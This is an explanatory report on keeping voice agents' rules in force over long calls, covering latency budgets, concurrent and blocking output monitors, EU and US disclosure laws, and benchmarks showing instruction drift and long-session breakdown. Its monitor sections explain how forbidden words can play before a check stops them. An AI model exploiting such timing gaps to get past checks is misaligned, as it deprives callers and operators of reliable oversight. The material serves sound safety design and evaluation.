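# Keeping behavioral rules in force across long, low-latency voice conversations

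## What is a voice agent, and what rules must it keep?

A voice agent is a program that holds a spoken conversation and may also act for the caller, for example by making a booking. Businesses run voice agents on their phone lines, and many people know them from OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through features such as voice and dictation.

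A voice agent's rules are instructions it must follow for the whole call, such as telling callers that they are talking to a machine or booking nothing without a confirmation. They come from the operator (the business that runs the agent), the developer or the law. A voice agent speaks through a language model, a system that has learned from examples how to continue a conversation. Unlike an ordinary computer program, a language model usually follows instructions but not always. Rule drift occurs when the agent follows a rule it received earlier less often as the conversation gets longer. It is hard to manage in calls because they can last many minutes, the caller can interrupt at any point, and the agent has to answer within a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to check a sentence before the caller hears it.

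### Three designs

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's voice twice since it first appeared, and the three versions happen to cover the three main designs.

The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded system, meaning that it used three models in sequence. When a caller reports a broken boiler, a speech-to-text model transcribes the words, a large language model reads the transcript and writes an answer, and a text-to-speech model turns the answer into sound. The language model receives only text, so it misses a frightened voice or a hissing pipe in the background unless the transcript mentions it. OpenAI now calls this system's responses "slow and stilted". But the design makes rules easier to enforce, because the whole reply can exist as text before any sound plays, and the operator's software can read it and hold it back. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Migrate to GPT-Live*, developers who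 move to the newest models have to rebuild this check in the audio playback.

In all three designs, a language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words for text and short coded slices of sound for audio. The operator's instructions go into the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt and the conversation so far must fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Speech uses more tokens than a transcript of the same words, so a long call can fill the window. When that happens, OpenAI's earlier voice interface drops the oldest turns by default, according to the documentation of Pydantic, which makes software for building agents. A developer can choose to keep everything instead, but then gets an error when the window is full. GPT-Live, the newest system, can also compact its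 history by replacing older conversation with a summary or compressed form. Whether older turns are dropped or compacted, by the fortieth minute the model may no longer have the exact words the caller used in the second.

Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's second voice system, replaced the chain with a speech-to-speech model, a single model that takes in audio and puts out audio. This cut the delay and let the sound itself reach the model. The conversation still went in turns, each a stretch of speech by one party before the other takes over. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes a component that automatically detects when the user has started or stopped speaking. When it detects a stop, the model replies aloud, and the detector waits for the user to speak again.

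The simplest version treats silence as the end of the caller's turn, which is unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that a brief pause or background noise could be mistaken for the end of a turn, so the model interrupted people who were only thinking. LiveKit, whose software connects applications to voice models, documents an alternative in which a classifier uses the caller's words to predict whether they have finished. Engineers call it an interruption, or barge-in, when the caller speaks while the agent is speaking. The software then normally cuts the agent's audio and starts a new turn, regardless of what the agent was saying.

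GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. For example, it can say "mhmm" while the caller is still describing a fault. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares turn-taking voice models to a walkie-talkie and full-duplex ones to a telephone. Many times a second, GPT-Live chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt, or call a tool (a function in the operator's software, such as one that books an appointment). It passes harder work to a separate, slower model, the backend, while the conversation continues. Earlier full-duplex models include Moshi, which the research lab Kyutai released in 2024, and PersonaPlex, which Nvidia built on Moshi and released in January 2026. OpenAI's contribution was to bring the combination of full-duplex speech and a backend model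 to a mass audience.

In matched conversations of five to ten minutes, OpenAI's raters preferred the larger GPT-Live model to Advanced Voice Mode, the company's own older product, 75.7 percent of the time. These ratings measure how pleasant a conversation feels and don't directly show whether the model keeps its rules.

Full-duplex speech complicates rule-keeping because turns no longer have clear boundaries. OpenAI's earlier interface sends the developer's software a signal when the model has finished generating a spoken reply. GPT-Live sends no such signal, so the developer has to decide where one message ends and the next begins. To apply an instruction like "check every reply before it plays", someone must first define what counts as a reply.

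### What is different about speech

In a text chat, the operator's software can delete or replace a bad message, sometimes before the user has read it. On a call, as OpenAI warns developers, a corrective instruction "cannot retract audio already heard". The agent can say that it was wrong, but the caller may miss the correction. The server can finish generating speech while the player still has a second of audio waiting, and software that acts within that second can stop the unplayed words.

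Because generation runs ahead of playback, a transcript can contain words that were never played, so it doesn't prove what the caller heard. Suppose the agent begins, "I'm an AI assistant, and this call may be recorded," and the caller interrupts after "assistant". The transcript may show the full sentence, even though the caller heard nothing about recording. OpenAI tells developers to track playback separately, because transcript timestamps don't show exactly when each word played.

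A caller also has no screen to reread. A chat window can show the label "AI assistant" for an hour, but a spoken notice lasts a few seconds, and then the caller has to remember it. The caller also has to remember any details they need to check, such as the date and time of a visit.

Speakers can also overlap in a full-duplex call, so the captions for both can change at the same moment. For example, the caller might say "yes" between two free slots that the agent is reading out. OpenAI's guide makes the related point that "yes" may confirm a slot, acknowledge a question or refer back to an earlier suggestion. The order of messages usually makes the meaning clear in a text chat, but in speech, applying a rule that requires the caller's consent can depend on half a second of timing.

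### A repair company's phone line

OpenAI's guide contains a sample agent named Rowan, the appointment assistant of a fictional company called Northstar Repairs. Its system prompt tells it to speak "calmly and briefly", to look up free appointments with one tool and to book them with another. It must ask the caller to confirm the exact slot before booking. If the caller then changes the date, the earlier confirmation no longer counts, and the agent has to check availability again. Elsewhere, the guide describes a caller who tries to change another person's booking without permission, an attempt the operator's software has to block.

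A real company that sends people out to boilers and fuse boxes would also want a disclosure, a limit on advice and an emergency procedure. With these added, the repair line has one rule of each of five types.

| Type of rule | The rule on the repair line | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say that the agent is an AI and that the call may be recorded | At the start; the AI part again whenever the caller asks |
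| Action | Book only a slot the caller has confirmed, and never change another customer's booking | Each time the agent tries to use the booking system |
| Content | Give no advice on live gas or electrical repairs | In every sentence |
| Manner | Speak calmly and briefly | In every sentence |
| Standing duty | If the caller mentions a smell of gas, stop and give the emergency number | From the first second to the last, though the occasion may never come |

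In one example call, the agent makes its disclosure, the caller asks for Thursday, and the agent offers two o'clock. The caller accepts but, before the booking goes through, says "actually, Friday instead", which voids the confirmation. A few minutes later the caller, who is cold and doesn't want to wait until Friday, asks how to restart the boiler with the cover off. The agent declines. The caller asks again, claiming to have done it before and to need only a reminder of which valve comes first. In the eighteenth minute, the caller interrupts the agent as it reads back the address to say, "Sorry, it just stinks of rotten eggs in here."

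That last remark contains neither "gas" nor "leak", and it comes while the agent is speaking. Nothing in the previous eighteen minutes involved the standing duty, but that duty now takes priority over the booking, the address and keeping replies short. It is the only one of the five rules where a single failure could kill someone.

Breaches of the other rules vary in how easy they are to find. A wrong booking leaves a record in the company's system, which an auditor can compare with what the caller agreed to. With forbidden repair advice, the auditor has only the agent's words, and must judge whether "turn the left one a little" was advice on a live gas appliance. Breaches of manner are even harder to identify because no exact word marks the point where a reply stops being brief. A single long-winded answer does little harm, so it matters more whether the agent grows wordier over the whole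 call. The disclosure is the rule an impatient caller is most likely to talk over, though it looks like the easiest to keep because it comes first, when the conversation is short and the system prompt is recent.

### Duties that come from the law

Some rules come from legislators, and a few of those still bind the agent after the greeting. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people are explicitly told whenever they are dealing directly with one, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The Commission's longer, non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) recommends an explicit spoken statement at the start of phone calls. A distinctive tone is not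 enough by itself, and neither is a vague reference to an "assistant". By that standard, the greeting in OpenAI's sample prompt, which gives only the name Rowan and the company, would be insufficient unless the voice were obviously artificial.

The Commission thinks one prominent notice will probably be enough in most cases. It expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including calls with children or elderly people, financial or health advice, complaints handling, and situations where people need to stay aware of what an AI agent is doing and keep control of it. For voice, it suggests reminders in longer interactions, especially those with interruptions. A repair line that takes bookings from the general public is arguably a borderline case, and a cautious operator would repeat the notice in a long call. In every setting, the agent must also disclose what it is whenever the caller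 asks or seems likely to be confused about it, which can happen at any point in the call. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

Several American states require regular reminders that a companion chatbot, a system that can sustain a relationship with the user, is not human. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to give this reminder to users they know to be minors at least every three hours of continuing interaction, along with a reminder to take a break. It exempts bots used only for customer service, so it doesn't cover the repair line. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) sets the same interval for users of any age and allows the notice to be spoken. The Washington State Legislature has also adopted the three-hour interval,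 and it requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks. Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the interval to one hour for minors, according to the law firm Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. A timer can trigger the reminders, but the ban on claiming to be human applies to every sentence the model produces.

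California is replacing its three-hour reminder. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the successor bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The bill's text on the legislation tracker GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026) deletes the earlier duties towards known minors, including the reminder. From 1 July 2027, it instead requires an AI notice "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", with no fixed interval, and a default one-hour limit on a child's continuous session, which only a parent can change. The bill gives no date for the deletion. California bills normally take effect on the following 1 January, and if this one does, neither bill will require a recurring reminder in the first half of 2027.

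SB 1119 also comes close to naming rule drift. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may not switch on memory of past conversations by default unless it has effective guardrails against "the risk of degradation of the operator's child safety measures". The controls the law accepts for this purpose include limits on multiturn conversations.

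## How much time is there for a safety check?

There is very little time for a safety check if the agent is to answer as quickly as a person would. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages and found that speakers of all of them avoid talking over each other and keep the silence between turns short. Each language's average gap was within about a quarter of a second of the overall mean. For answers to yes-or-no questions, that mean was 208 milliseconds, according to the review *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, with Japanese speakers the fastest at 7 milliseconds and Danish speakers the slowest at 469. A later comparison of 24 languages, cited in the review *Human turn-taking development*, put the average at 59 milliseconds.

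These gaps are shorter than the time people need to prepare a reply. In *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, Levinson and Torreira (2015) report that preparing even a single word takes more than 600 milliseconds. They conclude that listeners predict how a turn will end and start planning their answer before it does. Gaps in telephone calls are not much longer. In one set of sixteen calls between American friends, the average gap was between 345 and 456 milliseconds, depending on how the researchers detected speech.

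Listeners can also take a longer silence as a sign that the answer is no. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome answers, and in experiments listeners start to suspect such an answer at about 600 milliseconds. Levinson and Torreira quote a phone call in which a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers his own question, "Probably not." Someone who asks the repair line for a Thursday appointment could also assume the answer is no while the agent is still checking the calendar.

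Callers may well give a machine more time to reply than they would give a friend. The closest evidence is *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti et al., 2025), a virtual reality study in which people talked with nine animated characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Participants rated the characters lower when delays were longer, and found delays harder to bear beyond four seconds. A spoken "Hmm, let's see..." with a thinking gesture softened the effect, while a loading icon with a processing sound made no significant difference. Unlike callers, participants could see that the character was still there. The shortest delay was 1.5 seconds, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would notice an extra 0.3 seconds on a fast reply.

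### How long voice agents take

Current agents are already slow by these standards, even without a safety check. For *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues wrote a program that played recorded lines from a trucking company negotiating a price, and timed the silence until the agent's answer reached the listener's end. They tested two cascaded systems, built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit Agents, and OpenAI's full-duplex GPT-Live. Over 77 calls per system, the median wait was 2.6 seconds for Pipecat, 3.1 for LiveKit and 2.4 for GPT-Live. In all three, one answer in twenty took more than 4.5 seconds. Replies that needed no tool took about 1.8 to 2.1 seconds.

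OpenAI advertises 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live. By its own timestamps, GPT-Live did begin to answer 0.8 seconds after the speaker finished, but the advertised figure leaves out the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service, which took roughly another 1.4 seconds. The frameworks' own figures were also shorter than the wait the listener heard, by 9 percent for Pipecat and 22 percent for LiveKit. An operator who plans a check around a vendor's number will therefore overestimate the time available. The test used one recorded speaker, one Wi-Fi connection and no telephone network, so the exact values would differ elsewhere.

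Users wait longer when the agent has to call tools. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 100 recorded requests, many of which required several tool calls in a row. The average time to the first word ranged from 3.9 to 8.8 seconds, even though the simulated tools replied instantly. In *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), the three most accurate cascaded systems averaged more than five seconds on turns with a tool call. Two others stayed below 2.7 seconds but made more mistakes. Developers already have to trade accuracy against speed, and a safety check also takes time.

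Two developers' budgets show how time is allocated in a cascaded system, though the figures are planned rather than measured. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) sets targets for an agent's first launch, and *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a budget for medical calls.

| Stage | Twilio's target | Twilio's upper limit | Budget for medical calls |
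|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the speech and decide that the caller has finished | 350 ms | 500 ms | 150–300 ms |
| Produce the first words of the reply | 375 ms | 750 ms | about 500 ms |
| Produce the first sound | 100 ms | 250 ms | 100–200 ms |
| Whole wait | 1,115 ms | 1,400 ms | under about 1,000 ms |

Twilio's totals also include the network and its buffers. Neither budget has a line for safety.

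The measured times were longer than planned. In the trucking calls, the language model took about 0.7 seconds to produce its first words. LiveKit's detector usually took 0.58 seconds to detect that the speaker had finished, but in 31 percent of replies it predicted more speech and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds.

A safety check can run during part of that wait, but only on the *caller's* words. LiveKit's final transcript was ready about 0.24 seconds after the speaker stopped. Subtracting the medians leaves about a third of a second before the detector signaled that the speaker had finished, then 0.7 seconds while the language model generated its first words. A check for signs of a gas leak could therefore run for about a second without adding to the caller's wait. This is a rough estimate because medians of separate stages don't combine exactly. GPT-Live leaves less time because software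 that reads the transcript has to start later. Popoca Moran and colleagues received the text of the speaker's last word about 1.1 seconds after the speaker finished.

None of this helps with checking the agent's own words, which don't exist until the wait for a reply is nearly over. The operator can either let the caller hear them while a check runs or hold them back until they pass.

### What a late check costs

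A concurrent check runs while the speech plays and tries to stop it if something is wrong. The number of words spoken before the speech stops can be calculated from three quantities. The results below are worked examples, not measurements.

Suppose that playback stops *d* seconds after the model generates the first wrong word. If *b* seconds of audio are already waiting in the player at that moment, the wrong word has to wait *b* seconds for its turn. The caller then hears only the remaining *d* − *b* seconds, or nothing at all if the queue is longer than the delay. At a speaking rate of *r* words a second:

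words heard ≈ *r* × max(0, *d* − *b*)

At 2.5 words a second, a stop that comes after 1.2 seconds lets through three words if no audio is buffered, or half a word if one second is buffered. Three words can be enough to break a rule, since "remove the cover" is a complete instruction and is forbidden on the repair line.

The formula assumes a steady speaking rate and a player that can discard its whole queue at once. The delay *d* includes the time for the transcript to reach the monitor, for the monitor to decide, and for the stop command to reach the player. Often the monitor also needs to read further before it can detect a problem, because "turn the left" could still end in "page". OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* gives another reason for delay. A corrective instruction can interrupt the model's speech, but the operator's software has to mute the output and discard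 the queue itself to make sure that the audio doesn't reach the caller.

The queue rarely stays the same length throughout a reply. If a system generates audio five times as fast as it plays, and nothing limits the queue, a word that will play *p* seconds into the reply is ready after *p*/5 seconds and waits in the queue for the remaining 0.8*p*. With *d* still at 1.2 seconds, the stop comes in time for any word that plays at 1.5 seconds or later. At this speaking rate, roughly the first four words play before then, and if one of them breaks a rule, the caller hears at least part of it. This is a problem when the caller has asked a yes-or-no question, because "yes" alone may break the rule.

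### What a blocking check costs

A blocking check lets nothing out until it has passed, so the price is silence. To check a sentence as a whole, the software has to wait until the model has generated all of it and then for the check to finish. If the sentence lasts *L* seconds when spoken, the system generates audio at *k* times speaking pace, and the check takes *c* seconds:

added delay ≈ *L* / *k* + *c*

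This is again a calculation. It assumes that without the check, playback would start as soon as the first audio arrived. With a check that takes 0.3 seconds, the formula gives these delays:

| Speech held back | Audio generated at speaking pace | Audio generated five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| A four-second sentence | 4.3 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| A one-second fragment | 1.3 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

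Nearly all of the 4.3 seconds is spent waiting for the model to finish the sentence, so a faster checker would hardly help. Holding shorter pieces reduces the delay, but the checker then has to judge two or three words at a time. A cascaded system can check the text before converting it to speech. If its language model writes the same ten-word sentence in, say, 0.2 seconds, waiting for the text and running the same check adds only half a second.

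When generation is fast, the caller notices a pause only at the start of the reply, because the system has ample time to generate and check the second sentence while the first plays for four seconds. When generation runs at speaking pace, there are no further pauses either, but everything the agent says stays 4.3 seconds behind the model.

That lag is especially harmful to a full-duplex model. Such a model typically works frame by frame, taking in a fraction of a second of the caller's audio and producing the same amount of its own. It can't produce the sound for three seconds from now, because that sound should depend on what the caller does in the meantime. So *k* stays close to one and the queue close to empty, which is the worst case in both formulas. Delaying its speech also puts the model out of sync with the caller. Its "mhmm" arrives four seconds late, and when the caller says "yes",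 the model may take this as an answer to a question that is still in the buffer.

An operator could instead delay all of the model's audio by a fixed amount and have a monitor check the words before they play. With a delay of 1.2 seconds, the monitor from the earlier example would stop a wrong word just before it played. This adds much less delay than holding whole sentences, but every reply comes 1.2 seconds later, including the great majority that break no rule. A model that generates audio ahead of playback gets the same protection for most of its reply without the added delay.

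### How far ahead real systems run

The evidence on this is thin. *Beyond Answering* (2026) describes a research system that talks about live video and delivered its first audio after 344 milliseconds. The paper also reports the time until the last audio arrived, divided by the length of the spoken reply. The median ratio was well below one, so speech arrived faster than it played, even with 16 sessions running at once. But this is one experimental system, and "well below one" is too vague to show whether the factor of five in the examples is generous or modest.

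OpenAI doesn't give a queue length for GPT-Live, but it tells developers to discard queued audio when a check fails, which implies that a queue can exist. GPT-Live stamps each word with its position in the session's audio. Over a typical 119-second stretch of the trucking calls, these stamps moved ahead of the computer's clock by only 0.8 seconds. This is consistent with a model that works at about the pace of the call, but it doesn't show how much audio is waiting at any given moment. To measure *b*, an operator would have to log when audio arrives and when it plays.

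These calculated delays add to waits that are already long. Adding 4.3 seconds to GPT-Live's median of 2.4 seconds gives 6.7 seconds, slightly more than the longest delay that Maslych and colleagues tried. Adding the half-second text check to Pipecat's 2.6 seconds gives 3.1 seconds, which is no slower than LiveKit was without any check. OpenAI acknowledges that buffering adds latency, and for most applications it recommends monitoring the transcript while the conversation continues. However, it tells developers to block any action that needs approval until its check has passed. A booking is easier to delay than a spoken sentence, because a tool call already added about a second in the trucking calls, and a 0.3-second check is a modest addition to that.

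A short phrase can cover part of the silence. In *Thinking While Speaking* (Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues, 2026), a small, fast model started talking while a larger one worked out the answer, and 18 users rated the result significantly more responsive than a large model alone. The small model makes up its opening phrases, so those would need checking too, whereas the operator can approve a fixed phrase such as "Let me look at that" in advance. The drawback of fillers is that the agent has to be sure it is its turn to speak. Ultravox, one of the systems that Lin and colleagues tested, put a filler before the substance of 88 percent of its responses, and 48 percent of the time it started speaking before the user had finished.

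## Do voice models follow their instructions less as a call goes on?

How much checking a call needs depends on how often the speaking model breaks a rule when nothing checks it. A test that scores single replies gives a rate per turn. The operator cares about whole calls, where the figure can be far worse. If the agent keeps a rule in a share *p* of its turns, and each turn is independent of the others, then over *n* turns:

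chance of a call without a breach = *p*ⁿ

If an agent follows a rule in 99 percent of turns, it will get through 55 percent of 60-turn calls without breaking the rule. To get through 95 percent of them, it would have to follow the rule in 99.91 percent of turns.

Turns in a real call probably aren't independent, which can greatly change the share of calls with no breaches. At 99 percent compliance per turn, sixty-turn calls average 0.6 breaches each, however the breaches are spread. If one caller in a hundred presses for repair advice and gets it in every reply, and no other call has a breach, 99 percent of calls are clean. If no call has more than one breach, only 40 percent are clean. The formula's 55 percent, which assumes independent turns, is between these extremes. An operator can find its own agent's rate only by checking whole calls and counting how many are clean.

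Language models also tend to imitate their own earlier replies. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) gave models scripted conversations of three to eight turns and scored only the final reply. On tasks that tested whether a model still followed an earlier instruction, scores held steady or rose as the recordings got longer. The researchers attribute this to the earlier replies in the script, which already obeyed the instruction and so gave the models examples to copy. If they are right, each reply that follows a rule makes the rule easier to follow in the next reply. A breach may make the rule harder to follow, but the benchmark can't test this because its scripts contained no breaches.

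The exponent should also count only the occasions when a rule applies, since some rules rarely do. The repair line's gas warning may come up only once in a call, in the eighteenth minute, and then only the rate at that point matters. Rule drift changes *p* itself. If *p* falls evenly from 99 to 95 percent over 60 turns, the chance of a clean call is 16 percent, compared with 55 percent if *p* stays at 99. A test with 100 conversations could easily miss a fall of four points. Researchers have found much larger falls in speech.

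### Speaking styles fade within four turns

The clearest evidence of drift concerns speaking style. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) had a simulated user ask speech models, in its first turn, to keep one style for the whole conversation. They tested ten styles: a sad, happy, angry or neutral tone, a North American or Indian accent, and a loud, quiet, fast or slow voice. Each of 100 topics began with an opener such as "How can I fight off sleepiness?" The simulated user, built from the text model GPT-5 mini and a speech synthesizer, then kept the conversation going with short remarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini Live, and the open models Qwen2.5-Omni and Step-Audio 2 mini each gave four replies for every one of the 1,000 combinations of style and topic.

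The study uses two metrics. The first is IF₁, the instruction-following rate in the first reply, which shows whether the model can produce the style at all. The second is the degradation rate *D*, the average drop from that starting point over the three later replies:

*D* = [max(IF₁ − IF₂, 0) + max(IF₁ − IF₃, 0) + max(IF₁ − IF₄, 0)] / 3

GPT-4o mini's sad voice gives the most extreme result. Its rate fell from 85 percent to 32, 18 and 9, drops of 53, 67 and 76 points, so *D* is 65.3.

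| Sad voice | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 32% | 18% | 9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 65% | 44% | 45% | 26.7 |
| Gemini Live | 72% | 54% | 47% | 51% | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 17% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 14.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 17% | 4% | 4% | 1% | 14.0 |
| Cascaded baseline | 62% | 58% | 60% | 64% | 2.0 |

The baseline in the last row is a cascaded system in which GPT-5 mini writes the words and Google's Gemini-TTS speaks them. Its score held steady, but its speech synthesizer received the style instruction again at every turn and didn't have to retain it, so the baseline serves as an upper bound. Every system had the same topics and scoring, so the baseline's steady score also shows that neither caused the decline.

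*D* needs careful interpretation because it counts drops and ignores rises, so random variation alone makes it positive. With 100 conversations, chance would produce a *D* of about two or three points. *D* can also be low because the model could barely produce the style to begin with. Step-Audio 2 mini sounded angry in 1 percent of first replies, so that rate could hardly fall. *D* is also low for styles the model uses by default, such as GPT-4o's North American accent, which it kept in every reply.

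Drift also varied a lot with the style. Gemini Live kept an Indian accent in all its replies and GPT-4o in at least 97 percent, while GPT-4o mini fell from 89 to 26 percent. The slow voice is probably the closest style to the repair line's "calmly". With that style, Gemini Live barely changed, GPT-4o fell from 100 to 87 percent, GPT-4o mini from 99 to 70, and Step-Audio 2 mini from 81 to 42. An operator can't assume that a model that keeps following one instruction will do the same with another.

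GPT-4o followed instructions less reliably when the user added a second one. When the user asked for an Indian accent in the first turn and a slow pace in the second, the share of replies with both fell from 88 percent in the second reply to 59 percent in the fourth. By then, only 70 percent had the accent, compared with 97 percent when it was the only instruction. Gemini Live followed both instructions in 99 percent of replies. Newer instructions can also lose their effect. When the user asked for anger and then replaced it with sadness, GPT-4o sounded sad in 82 percent of replies right after the change and in 40 percent two replies later.

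### Instructions in the system prompt

In all of these experiments, the user gave the instruction. Operators put their rules in the system prompt, where instructions about speaking style worked less well. GPT-4o sounded sad in 39 percent of first replies when the instruction was in the system prompt, half the rate when the user asked. It used an Indian accent in 50 percent of first replies and 6 percent of fourth replies, compared with 100 and 97 percent when the user asked. GPT-4o mini never produced the accent in its first reply with the system prompt, but did so 89 percent of the time when the user asked. Step-Audio 2 mini was less consistent. With the instruction in the system prompt, it used the fast voice less often in its first reply but more often in every later one.

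Operators should test separately whether the agent follows each rule in its first reply, because a rule it ignores from the start needs a different fix from one it follows less as the call goes on. Compliance with instructions about timing can also be low from the start. In *Instruct-FD* (2026), the best of six full-duplex systems obeyed instructions on when to speak, wait or interrupt 64.4 percent of the time, in scenarios with only about two replies from the model.

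Lin, Chiang and Lee also measured attention in Step-Audio 2 mini, whose code and weights are public. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. The words of the "speak slowly" instruction received 8.55 percent of the attention during the first reply, 1.70 percent during the second and 0.59 percent during the fourth. Over the same replies, the instruction-following rate fell from 81 to 42 percent.

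This fits the idea that the instruction gets lost in a growing conversation, but it is weak evidence of a cause. Some fall in attention is unavoidable because the model spreads the same total over more tokens. The results for the fast-voice instruction also don't match the pattern closely. Attention to it fell almost identically, from 8.30 to 0.56 percent, but the rate at which the model followed it dropped once, from 89 to 64 percent, and then stayed near 60. The commercial models could also nearly always repeat the instruction when asked, so they still had access to it.

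Software did all the scoring, and its reliability varied by style. For accents, a classifier agreed well with human listeners (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For emotions, kappa was only 0.48, and even the cascaded baseline was scored as angry just 17 percent of the time when told to sound angry. For speed and volume, the software compared each reply with the same words read neutrally by the same model and counted any difference in the right direction as a success. A model that ignored the instruction would therefore score about 50 percent, so Step-Audio's 42 percent for the slow voice means it had stopped following that instruction. The weak agreement on emotions makes the exact emotion figures doubtful, but scoring errors could hardly explain why the sad voice's score fell from 85 to 9 percent while the baseline's stayed level.

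### Following the caller's requests

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a voice model keeps doing what the caller asks. An automated examiner, OpenAI's speech model GPT-Realtime, plays the caller and works through a list of goals. For a restaurant booking, it asks for a table, gives the size of the party, leaves a phone number, and finally asks the model to confirm everything. It moves on only when the model has met the current goal, and otherwise rephrases or repeats the request. A fast version of the examiner sometimes interrupts, while a slow version waits for the model to finish.

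The conversations belong to four families. Daily tasks involve things like orders and appointments. In correction tasks, the examiner changes its request, for example from a cold coffee to a hot one. Entity tracking tasks test whether the model can tell what a phrase like "the quieter one" refers to as the choice shifts. In safety tasks, the examiner makes hazardous requests across 11 subjects, such as illegal technology, privacy and medical problems. The model should decline and redirect the caller, even under pressure.

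A text model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each exchange from 1 to 5 on timing and on instruction following, and Lin, Kuan and colleagues averaged the scores in 15-second bins. Both scores fell over time in all three systems they tested: GPT-Realtime, Moshi and Freeze-Omni, an open speech model. Timing declined gradually. Instruction following often dropped quickly and sometimes recovered, but rarely to its starting level. GPT-Realtime and Moshi often regained some of the loss with the slow examiner, whereas Freeze-Omni's scores kept falling with both the slow and the fast one. Scores declined fastest on daily and correction tasks, which the researchers attributed to small mistakes that carry over from turn to turn.

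These curves are weaker evidence of rule drift than they look. "Instruction following" here mostly means meeting the examiner's latest request, not obeying a rule the agent heard long before. Later requests may also be harder, since confirming a whole booking depends on everything before it. And because the examiner repeats itself until the model succeeds, conversations that go badly last longer and probably make up more of the late bins. *SCB*, a benchmark of spoken arithmetic, similarly warns that wrong answers late in its own conversations may come from mishearing, lost information or a plain miscalculation (*SCB*, 2026).

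Still, other tests have also found a decline. MTR-DuplexBench found one in full-duplex models over successive rounds, and *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found that in text chats, accuracy on even a single instruction fell by more than 11 percent as the conversation grew longer.

The safety results would matter most to the repair line, but each conversation received only one safety score, so they can't show whether safety changed during a call. GPT-Realtime averaged 4.4 out of 5 with the fast examiner and 4.5 with the slow one, Freeze-Omni 3.9 and 4.3, and Moshi 3.7 and 3.5. The automatic judge's safety scores correlated with human ratings at 0.69, which is close enough to compare systems but not to certify one.

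### When the model stops working

Some models stop holding a conversation over longer calls. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 90 simulated conversations of up to ten minutes with each of four open full-duplex models: Moshi, PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat. The conversations were on everyday topics, such as home cooking or a weekend hobby. The simulated user was unusually considerate and always waited for the model to finish. If the model stayed silent for three seconds, the simulated user rephrased its remark, and after three such silences in a row, it ended the call.

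The researchers scored every minute separately. A language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on whether they made sense. The researchers also measured the word error rate by comparing the text the voice model generated for itself with a transcript of the audio it produced. The table gives both scores for the first and last minute.

| Model | Remarks left unanswered | Conversation quality | Word error rate | Calls ended early |
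|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0% → 30% | 4.9 → 1.1 | 5.8% → 97.9% | 19% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.4% → 36% | 4.6 → 1.0 | 10.1% → 98.7% | 30% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 8% → 76% | 4.8 → 4.3 | 2.4% → 15.5% | 67% |
| Moshi | 3% → 93% | 4.8 → 2.0 | 2.5% → 6.4% (ninth minute) | 97% |

The models broke down in different ways and at different times. PersonaPlex got worse throughout, with its quality score falling to 3.6 in the fifth minute and 2.7 in the seventh. Raon-SpeechChat still scored 3.6 in the eighth minute, then fell sharply. For both models, the speaker in the last minute sounded little like the speaker in the first. Moshi's answers grew poorer until the ninth minute, when the share of unanswered remarks jumped from 13 to 70 percent. In one call it repeated "I've got a few things" eight times, and the simulated user asked whether the audio had glitched.

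MiniCPM-o 4.5's typical delay before answering grew from 0.4 seconds to 1.9 seconds by the ninth minute, and then in most cases it stopped answering. The answers it did give remained sensible. Its final quality score of 4.3 covers only the 30 of 90 calls that still had enough speech to rate, and the rating ignores silence, so the score alone makes the model look better than it was.

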